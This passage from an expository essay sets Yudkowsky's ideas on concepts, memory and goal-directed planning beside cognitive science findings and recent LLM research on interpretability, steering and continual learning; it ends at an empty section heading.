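*Prototype theory* explains these findings by supposing that the mind stores a summary of each category, something like its average member, and compares new things with it. *Exemplar theory*, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, supposes that the mind instead stores the individual members it has encountered and adds up how similar a new thing is to each of them.

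An experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) seemed to favour prototypes, but exemplar theory also predicts its result. They made patterns of nine dots by shifting the dots of an original, and taught people to sort the shifted versions. Afterwards people sorted the original, which they had never seen, about as well as the patterns they had studied. To see how exemplar theory predicts this, suppose the studied patterns lie at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line, and similarity halves with each unit of distance. The unseen average, 5, has a total similarity to the studied patterns of 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.25. The studied pattern at 8 scores only slightly higher, at 1.33, and a new pattern at 9 scores much lower, at 0.66.

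Judgments about spoons are harder for the simplest prototype theory to explain. Medin and Edward Shoben reported in 1988 that people find small metal spoons more typical than small wooden ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than large metal ones. A prototype that records the usual size and the usual material separately can't produce this pattern, but a collection of remembered spoons can. People may well use both methods, and the choice between the theories matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than the fact that both were built to explain recognition.

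### What a concept has to do

Yudkowsky called the core of a concept its *kernel*, a pattern that the mind extracts from experience. He set three requirements for it. The kernel must both recognise instances and alter mental imagery, so that a mind that can recognise red things can also imagine a red lemon. It must have enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, as "triangular" does with "light bulb". Finally, a mind must be able to learn it from experience with a practical amount of computing.

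He thought recognising red was nearly trivial, since an ordinary neural network could learn it from labelled examples. Imposing red on an imagined object is harder. If a program paints every point of an imagined lemon the same red, it destroys the shading and texture, leaving a flat lemon-shaped patch. One might train a second network to alter images until the first one classifies them as red, but the flat patch would score at least as well as a properly shaded red lemon, and so would a tomato.

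Later research confirmed this worry. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that recognition networks would label with great confidence. Some of the results looked like television static, yet the networks classified them as robins or cheetahs with over 99% confidence. Evidently, a network can be good at detecting an object while containing very little of the information needed to draw it.

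Prototypes also make it hard to explain how concepts combine. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Averaging the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" gives something between a dog and a trout rather than a guppy. Yudkowsky wanted concepts to have separate aspects that a mind can select, as when something looks like chocolate but doesn't taste like it.

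He regarded each requirement as a serious challenge, and meeting all three at once as *the* fundamental challenge of building a system that learns reusable pieces. This seems to be because a format that suits one job tends to work badly for another. A stored picture is easy to put into an imagined scene but hard to take apart. Verbal labels combine freely, but nobody can draw something from its label alone. A computer program could in principle do everything a concept must, but searching through possible programs takes so much computation that it makes AIXI useless in practice. So he suspected that people use a special format close to that of sensory imagery, in which the same pattern drives both recognition and imagination.

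### The red keys

In his simplest example, an AI playing a game has to find the keys that open a lock, and the hidden rule is that red ones work. In an invented version with numbers, each key has a hue in degrees around the colour wheel, with red at 0, yellow at 60 and green at 120, and the available keys are spread evenly over all 360 degrees. Five keys have worked, with hues of 2, 5, 8, 4 and 6. Their mean is 5, and they differ from it by −3, 0, 3, −1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 20, so the standard deviation is the square root of 20/5, which is 2. Five random hues would all fall within six degrees of one another only about once in 2.6 million tries, so a process that constantly checks for clusters should flag this one.

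The kernel is then "hue: 5, give or take 2". A new key with a hue of 7 is one standard deviation from the centre and passes. A green key is 57.5 standard deviations away and fails, and a key with a hue of 10 is a borderline case. The concept therefore has a prototype and a fuzzy edge, consistent with Rosch's findings. To imagine a red key, the AI sends the same 5 to the feature controller for surface colour. It doesn't change brightness or outline, so the imagined key keeps its shadows and notches.

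If the rule is instead that red and green keys work in turn, the successful hues are 5, 120, 5, 120 and so on. Their mean is 62.5 and their standard deviation is 57.5, so the prototype is a yellow key, though no yellow key has worked. A method that allows two clusters would avoid this mistake, but it couldn't predict the next colour, because clusters don't record order. Yudkowsky's remedy was to build on earlier concepts. An AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" can record its successes as red, green, red, green, and use a general repetition detector to find the pattern.

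Clustering on one feature would also miss the spoons, whose usual size depends on their material. Yudkowsky expected a mind to need several methods of forming concepts, and he didn't expect even those to catch everything. For example, he guessed that if the colours of the right keys lay exactly on the surface of a sphere in colour space, people would never see the rule directly, even though it is mathematically simple.

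### Groups of five letters

The senses already detect colour, so learning "red" largely means attending to colour and ignoring the rest. In the classical view, all concept learning works this way, as a selective loss of information. Yudkowsky gives the counterexample of a category that includes "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" but not "ndaxfw", "qiqa", "r", "rvm" or "zinw". Its members have five letters each. A mind that doesn't perceive number has no "number" feature to attend to, so it has to construct one.

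He proposed that a mind can recognize a group of five by recalling another group of five as an example and pairing its members one by one with those of the new group, never using a member twice. If nothing is left over on either side, the new group has five members. With "hcfrb" as the example, "qiqa" leaves the b unpaired, and "ndaxfw" leaves the w. None of these steps is specific to numbers. By putting pegs in holes, an AI could learn that one thing can't be in two places and that one peg fills one hole before it ever needed the concept of five.

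The constructed concept takes more computing than a counter supplied by the programmer, but Yudkowsky thought it was worth it because the AI can take the concept apart. If the AI allows leftovers in the new group, it gets "five or more", and if it allows leftovers in the example, it gets "five or fewer". (His text reverses these two.) Comparing two new groups gives "as many as". A built-in counter of billiard balls may fail on groups of balls, or on the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer planned for those cases.

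An AI might also pass the test for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky noted that if an AI takes about the same time to process each object, it could form the concept of things that take about 20 milliseconds to understand. Similarly, infants who seemed to be counting in an experiment had turned out to be noticing the total length of the outlines.

The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, speak a language that apparently has no exact number words. In "Number as a cognitive technology" (2008), Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã volunteers could lay out a row of objects to match another row exactly, even for fairly large numbers, but made mistakes when they had to match a row from memory. So one-to-one pairing does seem to come before numbers. But keeping an example of exactly nine things in mind is apparently harder than Yudkowsky's procedure assumes, and may require number words.

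### Directions that stand for concepts

Researchers can look inside an LLM for something that serves the same function as kernels, though nobody designed kernels into it. While the model processes a token, its activity at each layer is a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Google's Gemma 2 9B), which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the further the point lies along the "bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents a bridge. A direction rarely matches a single number in the list, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers.

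A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that searches for such directions without a list of concepts to look for. Its encoder turns the model's activity *x* into a much longer list *a* of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training sets the numbers in W and b to reduce the difference between *x* and the rebuilt x̂, and penalises the use of many features at once. σ turns weak values into zeros, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Suppose the activity is (2, 2), and the available directions are "bridge" (1, 0), "fog" (0, 1) and "San Francisco" (0.71, 0.71). Two parts bridge and two parts fog rebuild it, but so do 2.8 parts San Francisco, which the penalty favours because it uses one feature instead of two. Researchers work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.

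Researchers can turn a feature up while the model writes, which they call *steering*. Anthropic did this with its Golden Gate Bridge feature, which detected the bridge in text and, when turned up, made the model write about it. However, the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

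The bridge may also have been a lucky case. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and scored each one on detecting a set of words and on making the model produce them. Few features scored well on both. Those that detected words well were mostly in the early layers, and those that made the model produce them were mostly in the late ones. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model write "school school school". Another never responded most strongly to the word "hair", yet turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

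Part of this split may come from the scoring. An LLM predicts the next token, so a feature that becomes active just before "hair" is responding usefully to the context, but Arad and colleagues would not count this as detection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, measured detection by topic. They chose features in Gemma 2 9B that were active in forum posts users had tagged with subjects such as baseball. Many of these features also steered the model towards the same subject, even when the researchers did not use evidence about their effects on output. Asking the model to write about baseball still worked better than steering it. The two results are compatible because the researchers kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, and while some features both detect a subject and steer towards it, most probably don't.

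There is also a mathematical reason to expect the detecting and steering directions to differ. Suppose one number in the model's activity is 3 + *n* for happy texts and 1 + *n* for sad ones, where *n* depends on the length of the text, and a second number is just *n*. The best detector uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, cancelling *n* and leaving 3 or 1. But to make a text happier, one should use the direction (1, 0), which raises only the first number, because changing the second would alter something to do with length.

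*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found this pattern in real models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detecting direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best steering directions were close to the difference between the average activity with the concept and the average without it. This counts against a literal reading of Yudkowsky's idea, in which one unchanged pattern is used for both detecting and steering. It is compatible with a looser reading, because a mind that stores the difference between the averages and knows how its features normally vary together can calculate the detector from them.

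As for combination, Anthropic reported in 2026 that when the concept "France" becomes active in a small set of internal patterns in its model Claude, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. A single representation thus gives access to several aspects of a concept, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex abilities.

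### Are an LLM's categories like ours?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with human ratings collected by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took each model's internal representation of every item and used a standard procedure to group similar representations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT reached 0.60, beating some models a hundred times its size. In one model that the team followed through training, most of this agreement appeared within the first tenth of training.

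The models matched people less well on typicality. If a model represents typicality as people do, it should place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most of the models that generate text, this closeness correlated with human ratings at less than 0.2, and for BERT at 0.38. The models seem to represent roughly which animals are birds, but not that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

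The study's boldest claim is that LLMs compress their categories more efficiently than people do, but lose meaning by doing so. Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by adding two quantities, with a lower total counting as more efficient. The first is the number of bits of information that the groups retain about which item is which. Dividing eight items into two groups of four retains 1 bit, and dividing them into four groups of two retains 2 bits. The second is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group. The models' groups had lower totals than human categories. But the distances are measured between the models' own representations, and the sorting procedure looks for groups that keep those distances small. Human categories were therefore very unlikely to score better, so we learn little from this result about how people think.

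The typicality result is more informative, but it may reflect the models' internal distances more than what they know. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models directly, with questions of the form "Suppose you meet a tiger. How likely is it to have stripes?" Their answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model. *Hey, guess what* (2026) also asked directly, about which everyday events are typical, but found that people and LLMs mostly disagreed across 28 combinations of model and prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, when it reasoned step by step, scored above 0.4 on both parts of the test. Text may be a poor guide to how events usually go because no one has to write it down.

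### Learning a category from one example

Yudkowsky's third requirement was that concepts be easy to learn, and children often seem to pick up a new word from one or two examples. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that could do this for handwritten characters. It represented a character as a set of instructions for moving a pen, and it searched for the strokes most likely to have produced each new one. In one test, it was given a single example of a character and had to find another copy among 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network they tried. It could also draw new copies, which judges told apart from human drawings only 52% of the time.

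The program comes close to meeting all three requirements in one small domain. It used the same strokes to recognise and draw characters, could combine them into new characters, and needed only one example. It also supports the knowledge claim, since its designers built in the knowledge that people write with strokes. Neural networks soon became much better at recognising the characters, but a 2019 review by Lake and his colleagues found much less progress on drawing and inventing them, and no single network that did all the tasks.

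Lake and Marco Baroni later got a neural network to learn and combine concepts without designing a format for them. In "Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network" (2023), the network and 25 people saw a handful of made-up words paired with coloured circles. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then someone who learns that "wif" means a green circle should know that "wif fep" means three green circles. People gave the right answer to about 81% of new phrases, and the network did about as well. Lake and Baroni had trained the network on a long series of similar puzzles with different meanings, and it learned how to represent the words from that practice. The result therefore doesn't prove that it could learn any kind of concept so quickly.

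Ordinary LLMs acquired some of this ability from predicting text. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues told the model that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, then asked it to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote about people who screeged at each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. The explanation didn't change the model's weights, so somebody would have to explain the word again in any later conversation.

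## What must a mind remember, and how?

Unlike GPT-3, a person who learns what "screeg" means may still know it next week. Psychologists usually distinguish four kinds of human memory. *Working memory* holds what someone is thinking about now, such as a phone number she is about to dial. *Episodic memory* stores particular events, such as the afternoon she first swam a length. *Semantic memory* stores facts and meanings, usually without a record of when she learned them. *Procedural memory* stores skills, such as swimming itself. Cases of brain damage suggest that these four kinds of memory rely on more than one store.

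### The patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Researchers called him H.M. until he died in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures, but from then on he could form almost no lasting memories of events. His intelligence was unaffected, and he still remembered his distant past.

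His working memory also survived. He once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by inventing sums that linked its digits, but soon after his attention moved elsewhere he could recall neither the number nor the sums. He could also learn skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a man with the opposite damage, who had normal long-term memory but could reliably repeat back only one or two digits.

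Episodic and semantic memory are harder to separate, because H.M. learned few new facts after the operation. But in 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They could not reliably say what had happened that day, yet they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and picked up a fairly normal stock of facts.

Forming categories doesn't seem to need much episodic memory either. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire found in 1993 that people with amnesia could judge whether new dot patterns belonged with a set they had studied as well as people without amnesia could. This seems to count against the exemplar theory of concepts, on which people categorize new things by comparing them with remembered examples. Its defenders reply that even very poor memories of the examples could be enough.

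### Two stores that learn at different speeds

H.M.'s old memories survived, so they must by then have depended on other parts of the brain, probably the neocortex. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed an explanation for why the brain doesn't store memories there in the first place.

Researchers first had to establish that memories move. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus lose memories from the 15 years or more before the damage but keep older ones. Experiments on rats rule out the simplest alternative, that every memory has a short-lived copy in the hippocampus and a permanent one elsewhere from the start. Rats that had received shocks in a particular cage showed no fear of it if researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of the shocks. If the researchers waited longer, the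 rats were much more afraid. The older memories survived the damage better than the recent ones, so they must have changed in the meantime.

On this theory, the hippocampus quickly stores a compressed sketch of each experience. Only a small fraction of its neurons store each sketch, so even similar experiences use mostly different neurons. A fragment of an experience can later bring back the whole. During rest and sleep the hippocampus replays these sketches, and each replay slightly adjusts the connections in the neocortex. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the hippocampus of rats, and found that cells which fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand.

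The neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which lets it apply what it knows about one thing to another. McClelland and colleagues illustrated this with a small neural network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learned statements such as "a robin can fly" about eight plants and animals. During 500 passes through the statements, its internal patterns first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. When the researchers added only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, and kept practising the old facts, the network correctly answered what a sparrow can do and what it has.

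### Catastrophic forgetting

The overlap that helps a network generalise also causes it to lose old knowledge. Suppose a network decides whether a bird can fly by adding a weight for "bird" to a weight for the species, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. All the weights start at 0. Training on robins raises "bird" and "robin" to 0.5 each, which gives the right total of 1. If training then switches to penguins, their total starts at 0.5 because they share the "bird" weight. To bring it down to 0, training lowers "bird" to 0.25 and "penguin" to −0.25, and the robin's total falls to 0.75. Training on another flightless species would lower the robin's total again.

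The damage comes from the order of learning, since the same three weights can store both facts. If training alternates between robins and penguins, the weights end at about 0.33 for "bird", 0.67 for "robin" and −0.33 for "penguin", which add up to 1 for robins and 0 for penguins.

McClelland and colleagues taught Rumelhart's network that penguins can swim but not fly. When they repeated only the new facts, the network learned them quickly but came to treat all the animals, and to some extent the plants, as flightless swimmers. Mixing the new facts with the old ones took much longer but did almost no harm to what the network had already learned.

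Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had found a more extreme case in 1989, with lists of word pairs. People who learn a list of pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list with pairs such as "locomotive–banana" can still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network had lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second right. They called this catastrophic interference, and AI researchers now usually call it *catastrophic forgetting*.

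One remedy is to give each item a pattern that overlaps little with the others. But Robert French pointed out that this also removes most of the benefit of shared structure, so the network would learn less about sparrows from robins. Using a fast store with separate patterns and a slow one with overlapping patterns avoids this trade-off. This argument supports the component claim better than brain anatomy does, because it gives a reason other learners might need two stores too.

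The neocortex doesn't always learn slowly, though. Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats which already knew where to find several flavours of food could learn where to find a new one in a single trial, and still remembered it after losing the hippocampus two days later. New knowledge that fits what an animal already knows may do little damage to older memories, so the neocortex can perhaps learn it quickly.

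Engineers use a similar remedy. DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games stored its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trained on random samples from it. R&D World quotes DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran as saying that complementary learning systems theory inspired this. It is one of the better examples of a theory of cognition helping builders, but it doesn't prove that they needed one, since Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique in 1992, before McClelland and colleagues published the theory.

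### Comparing every memory, or fuzzy hashing

Yudkowsky classed the hippocampus as "brainware", a distinct piece of wired-in machinery that interacts with the senses on an equal footing. Programmers would have to design its equivalent in an AI. He thought semantic networks had become popular partly because they spared researchers this work. He also distinguished a stored belief, which can apply repeatedly, from a stored episode, which describes a single event. A concept should remain linked to the episodes from which the mind formed it, so that thinking of light bulbs can bring back a memory of one breaking.

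Finding the right episode is a separate problem. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no particular evidence for his idea that the brain searches all its memories at once. Hearing "light bulb" makes people quicker to recognise related words such as "fragile", which suggested to him that even the brain gives some memories priority. He expected this kind of matching to be among the most computationally demanding things an AI would do, and suggested "fuzzy hashing" as a way to reduce the computation. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data and can use as a storage address. A fuzzy hash would give similar memories the same code.

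Yudkowsky did not say how to calculate one, but in 2002 the computer scientist Moses Charikar described a method that fits. Each memory is represented by a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from a central point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When the lists are long, the arrows for unrelated memories are nearly at right angles. A random plane through the centre then gives each arrow a digit, 1 if the arrow is on one side and 0 if it is on the other. Two arrows separated by an angle of θ degrees get the same digit with probability 1 − θ/180.

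Sixteen random planes give a 16-digit code, which is one of 65,536 possible addresses. Suppose an AI has a million memories, and one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the present scene. The angle between them is about 18.2 degrees, so each digit of their codes matches with probability 0.899, and all 16 match with probability 0.899^16, or about 0.18. One table would usually miss the memory, but the AI can keep 20 tables, each with its own random planes, and look in all of them. All 20 miss with probability 0.82^20, or about 0.02, so the AI finds the memory about 98% of the time.

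An unrelated memory matches each digit half the time, so it matches a full code only once in 65,536 cases. From a million such memories, each table returns about 15, and the 20 tables return about 300 in total. The AI calculates 320 digits for the new scene and then checks those 300 memories instead of all million.

The method often misses looser associations. It finds a memory with a similarity of 0.8 only about 40% of the time, and one with 0.7 about 17%. Codes of 12 digits would raise the 0.8 figure to about 73%, but the AI would then have to check nearly 4,900 unrelated memories. Yudkowsky expected such a method to miss connections like these.

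### Where an LLM keeps what it knows

LLMs use the method Yudkowsky thought might take too much computation. For each new token, a part of the network called *attention* calculates a list of numbers and compares it with a corresponding list for every earlier token in the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can take into account at once. The better an earlier token matches, the more its information affects the result. Reading a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons in each attention unit that works this way. This is practical because the chips that run LLMs do thousands of multiplications at once, unlike the computers he had in mind. Some designs do use hashing, such as Reformer, which Nikita Kitaev and colleagues published in 2020 and which used random projections to decide which tokens to compare.

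The context window serves as a working memory far larger and more exact than a person's. It also holds the episodes of the current conversation, but the model loses the window's contents when the conversation ends unless something saves them.

The weights correspond to semantic and procedural memory. They hold facts, grammar and the ability to write a program, but usually no record of where any of it came from. Ordinary use doesn't change them. Facts stored in the weights can also be hard to recall in reverse. In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. A model that has the relevant sentence in its context window can usually answer in both directions.

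Developers often add an external store of documents, notes or past conversations to serve as episodic memory. In *retrieval*, a program turns each passage into a list of numbers, searches for the passages closest to the current question, usually by an approximate method, and copies them into the context window. The store can grow almost without limit, and its contents don't interfere with one another. But the model can use only the stored passages that the search finds, and the usual arrangement has no counterpart to sleep that would turn stored episodes into general knowledge in the weights.

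An LLM with a good external store is in one way the reverse of H.M. It can look up what happened yesterday, but practice doesn't make it more skilful unless someone retrains it or it writes itself useful advice.

### Learning during use

If developers simply keep training an LLM on new data as it arrives, the model forgets catastrophically, as the small networks did. "Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues, measured this by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general questions it could previously answer. Ordinary training cut its score on those questions by 89%, and LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, cut it by 71%.

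Their own method cut it by only 11%, and the model learned just as much new information. The model has a large bank of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. This resembles the sparse codes of the hippocampus, and it raises French's worry about how widely the model can apply facts stored so separately.

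*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, compares an LLM to a person with amnesia like H.M.'s, who keeps old memories and is aware of the immediate present but can't form new lasting memories. The paper treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary LLM, attention responds to every token, and the weights never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds blocks between these extremes, with weights that change at different intervals. If one block changed every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000, the first would change 1,000 times over a million tokens and the second ten times. The fast blocks could adapt to the current text while the slow ones kept longer-lasting information. This extends McClelland and colleagues' two learning speeds to a range of speeds.

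Hope also learns how to change part of itself, because the network produces some of the quantities that control its own updates. In the team's 2025 results, a version with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) averaged about 57% on language and common-sense tests. An ordinary LLM of the same size averaged about 52%, but Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory that learns as it reads, also scored about 57%. These tests are weak evidence of how well a model learns over months, and the models were tiny by commercial standards. The paper does include experiments on continual learning, and it describes a way to convert an existing model.

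*VisionHOPE*, a follow-up from September 2026, applies the self-modifying part to images. It scans each image in four directions, with a separate learning module for each direction. It also limits the size of each update and includes a proof that accumulated updates can't amplify differences in the memory. This stability would matter in any system that keeps learning, but what these modules learn from one image falls far short of experience of a job.

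"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" (2025), by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, shows that a model can lose details when it stores what it reads in its weights. Their three-billion-parameter model keeps training as it reads, predicting each next token and adjusting some of its weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, it predicted text about as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at finding a specific detail planted in a long text. Keeping the gist but losing details is what one would expect of a slow memory store working without a fast one.

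Training can also move knowledge from the context window into the weights, somewhat as replay does in the brain. In "Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning" (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave one copy of a model a worked example to consult and trained a second copy, without the example, to match the first copy's behaviour. They reported that a model trained this way could learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Learning a handful of skills is still a modest test compared with learning over years of work.

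### Is continual learning the main missing piece?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", that employees are valuable mainly because they can build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student fails, the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next, who has to play well from the notes alone.

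Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took nearly the opposite view in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He thought continual learning might not be a barrier at all, because models generalise from very broad training and can learn a great deal within a context of a million tokens. He regarded lengthening the context as an engineering problem.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, which a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish in about six days. That is plenty of room for the documents most tasks require, though not for everything an employee sees in a year. Context also has an advantage over training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models often generalised more flexibly from information in the context window than from the same information learned by further training, for example when they had to reverse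 a relation.

However, a model may not use everything in its context window. In "NoLiMa" (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, to say which character has been to Dresden, a model might have to notice that one of them lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models did far worse. Yudkowsky expected this failure to make associations from matching that uses little computation, but here it occurred in models that compare everything in the context window. Newer models have probably improved.

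Amodei's case is strongest for facts, which someone can write down and a model can look up. Patel's is strongest for skills that nobody can fully put into words, the kind H.M. could still learn without remembering the lessons. But even with these skills, the problem may be more that models learn slowly than that they can't learn. Companies release new models every few months and can train them on records of how people used the old ones, mixing in older data to prevent forgetting. This would be a slow form of consolidation in which engineers choose what to replay, and it would rarely include what one office had recently taught its assistant.

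## How does a mind pursue goals?

An assistant that remembers everything an office has taught it still has to decide what to do next. Yudkowsky assigned such decisions to deliberation, the top level of his theory. He first considered how closely a mind's model must fit the world before the mind can act on it.

### Four grades of fit

Yudkowsky distinguished four grades of fit between a model and the world, each harder to achieve than the last. Suppose a gardener has seedlings in an unheated greenhouse in April. Her model has a *sensory* fit if it matches the world, as when she correctly believes it is 4 degrees inside. It has a *predictive* fit if she can also use it to foresee what will happen, for example that the temperature will fall below zero before dawn on a clear, still night. It has a *decisive* fit if she can also use it to choose the best action, by predicting what will happen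 if she leaves the seedlings alone, covers them with fleece or carries them indoors.

A *manipulative* fit lets her invent an action that wasn't on the list. If she has no fleece and no room indoors, she can work backward from the result she wants, a greenhouse that stays above zero. That requires something that gives off heat all night. Water holds a lot of heat, so she could stand buckets of hot water among the pots.

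Yudkowsky trusted the sensory grade least, because the match between model and reality may exist only in the programmer's mind. A programmer can name a variable "temperature" and come to believe the program knows how warm it is. Prediction is a better test because it can fail, and successful action is better still.

### Questions and goals

A gardener might wonder how cold her greenhouse will be at dawn, and she might also have the goal of keeping it above zero. On Yudkowsky's account, the question and the goal are both incomplete descriptions of the same event. Any temperature would answer the question, but only one above zero would satisfy the goal.

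Questions and goals also have different effects. In his words, "A question is a thought magnet and a goal is an action magnet." While the question is open, her mind looks for beliefs that bear on it, and a passing thought about clouds becomes interesting because clouds keep the ground warm. The goal affects what she does. If the question is important and hard enough, finding the answer can become a goal, and she gets up to check the forecast.

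Yudkowsky held that data programmers have labelled a "goal" is a goal only if it changes the AI's decisions, and that a "question" is a question only if it changes which thoughts the AI has. He was willing to let questions spread through a mind quite freely because he hoped that stray thoughts would be less dangerous than stray actions.

### How subgoals arise

A mind values some things for their own sake, and Yudkowsky called these supergoals. Everything else is desirable only as far as the mind predicts that it will lead to them. Suppose the gardener values living seedlings at 100 points. She thinks frost will kill them with probability 0.6 if she does nothing and 0.1 if she uses the buckets. Using the buckets raises the expected value from 40 to 90, so it is worth 50 points to her. Hot water inherits that value because she needs it for the buckets, and boiling the kettle inherits it from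 the hot water. These subgoals save effort because she can now concentrate on the kettle without working through the whole chain again.

A subgoal inherits the value of its parent goal imperfectly. Draining the central heating would supply hot water but leave the house cold. A planner therefore has to check for side effects and for actions that fit a subgoal's description without serving its purpose.

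Planning also requires knowing what causes what, which prediction doesn't need. If the neighbour always covers his plants before a frost, the gardener can predict a frost from his covers, but removing them won't prevent it. Similarly, if the seedlings will survive whatever she does, she can predict their survival with great confidence, but the buckets make no difference to it.

Yudkowsky did not think human motives are this orderly. The sex drive evolved because it led to children, but people don't pursue sex only as a step towards having children, as their use of contraception shows.

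### Why planning needs more than search

A computer could try to avoid all this by testing every possible plan. If a plan has 10 steps, with 20 possible actions at each, there are 20^10 plans, or about 10^13. At a million plans a second, testing them all would take nearly four months.

Searching from both ends is far quicker. The computer lists every sequence of five actions from the present situation, which gives 20^5, or 3.2 million. It then works backwards from the goal to list every sequence of five actions that would end there. If 20 actions could have led to each situation, this gives another 3.2 million. When a sequence from the first list ends in the situation where one from the second begins, the two form a complete plan. Listing all 6.4 million sequences would take about six seconds.

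This works only if the computer can reason backwards from the goal. A Rubik's cube is ideal, because it has one solved state and every turn is reversible. Chess is much less suitable, because a vast number of positions count as checkmate and a player can't tell at the start which one to aim for. If a planner has some landmarks along the way, it can search between them. With the right landmark after every two steps, it would have to search five stretches of 20^2 sequences each, or only 2,000 in all. The most obvious source of these landmarks is knowledge of causes, as Yudkowsky thought.

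Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon built this kind of reasoning into the General Problem Solver, which they began in 1957. Their method, *means-ends analysis*, compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. In Newell and Simon's example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. His car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

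The program could work on different kinds of problems, including logic proofs and puzzles. But for each kind, people had to supply the possible actions, the important differences, and usually a table of which actions reduce which differences, so they had done much of the thinking before the program started.

Subgoals can also interfere with each other. In a puzzle that Gerald Sussman made famous in the 1970s, block C sits on block A, block B is beside them, and the aim is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that first puts A on B has to take it off again to move B, while one that first puts B on C leaves A trapped under both blocks. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B, so the planner has to start one subgoal, complete the other and then return to the first.

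Yudkowsky thought that early AI researchers had mistaken one useful process, searching for an action that leads to the goal, for the core of thought. He saw it as one of many processes that suggest thoughts. Others detect that something belongs to a category or contradicts a belief, and further processes determine which suggestions deserve attention. A mind without these other processes may search efficiently through actions that are irrelevant to its problem.

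### The frame problem

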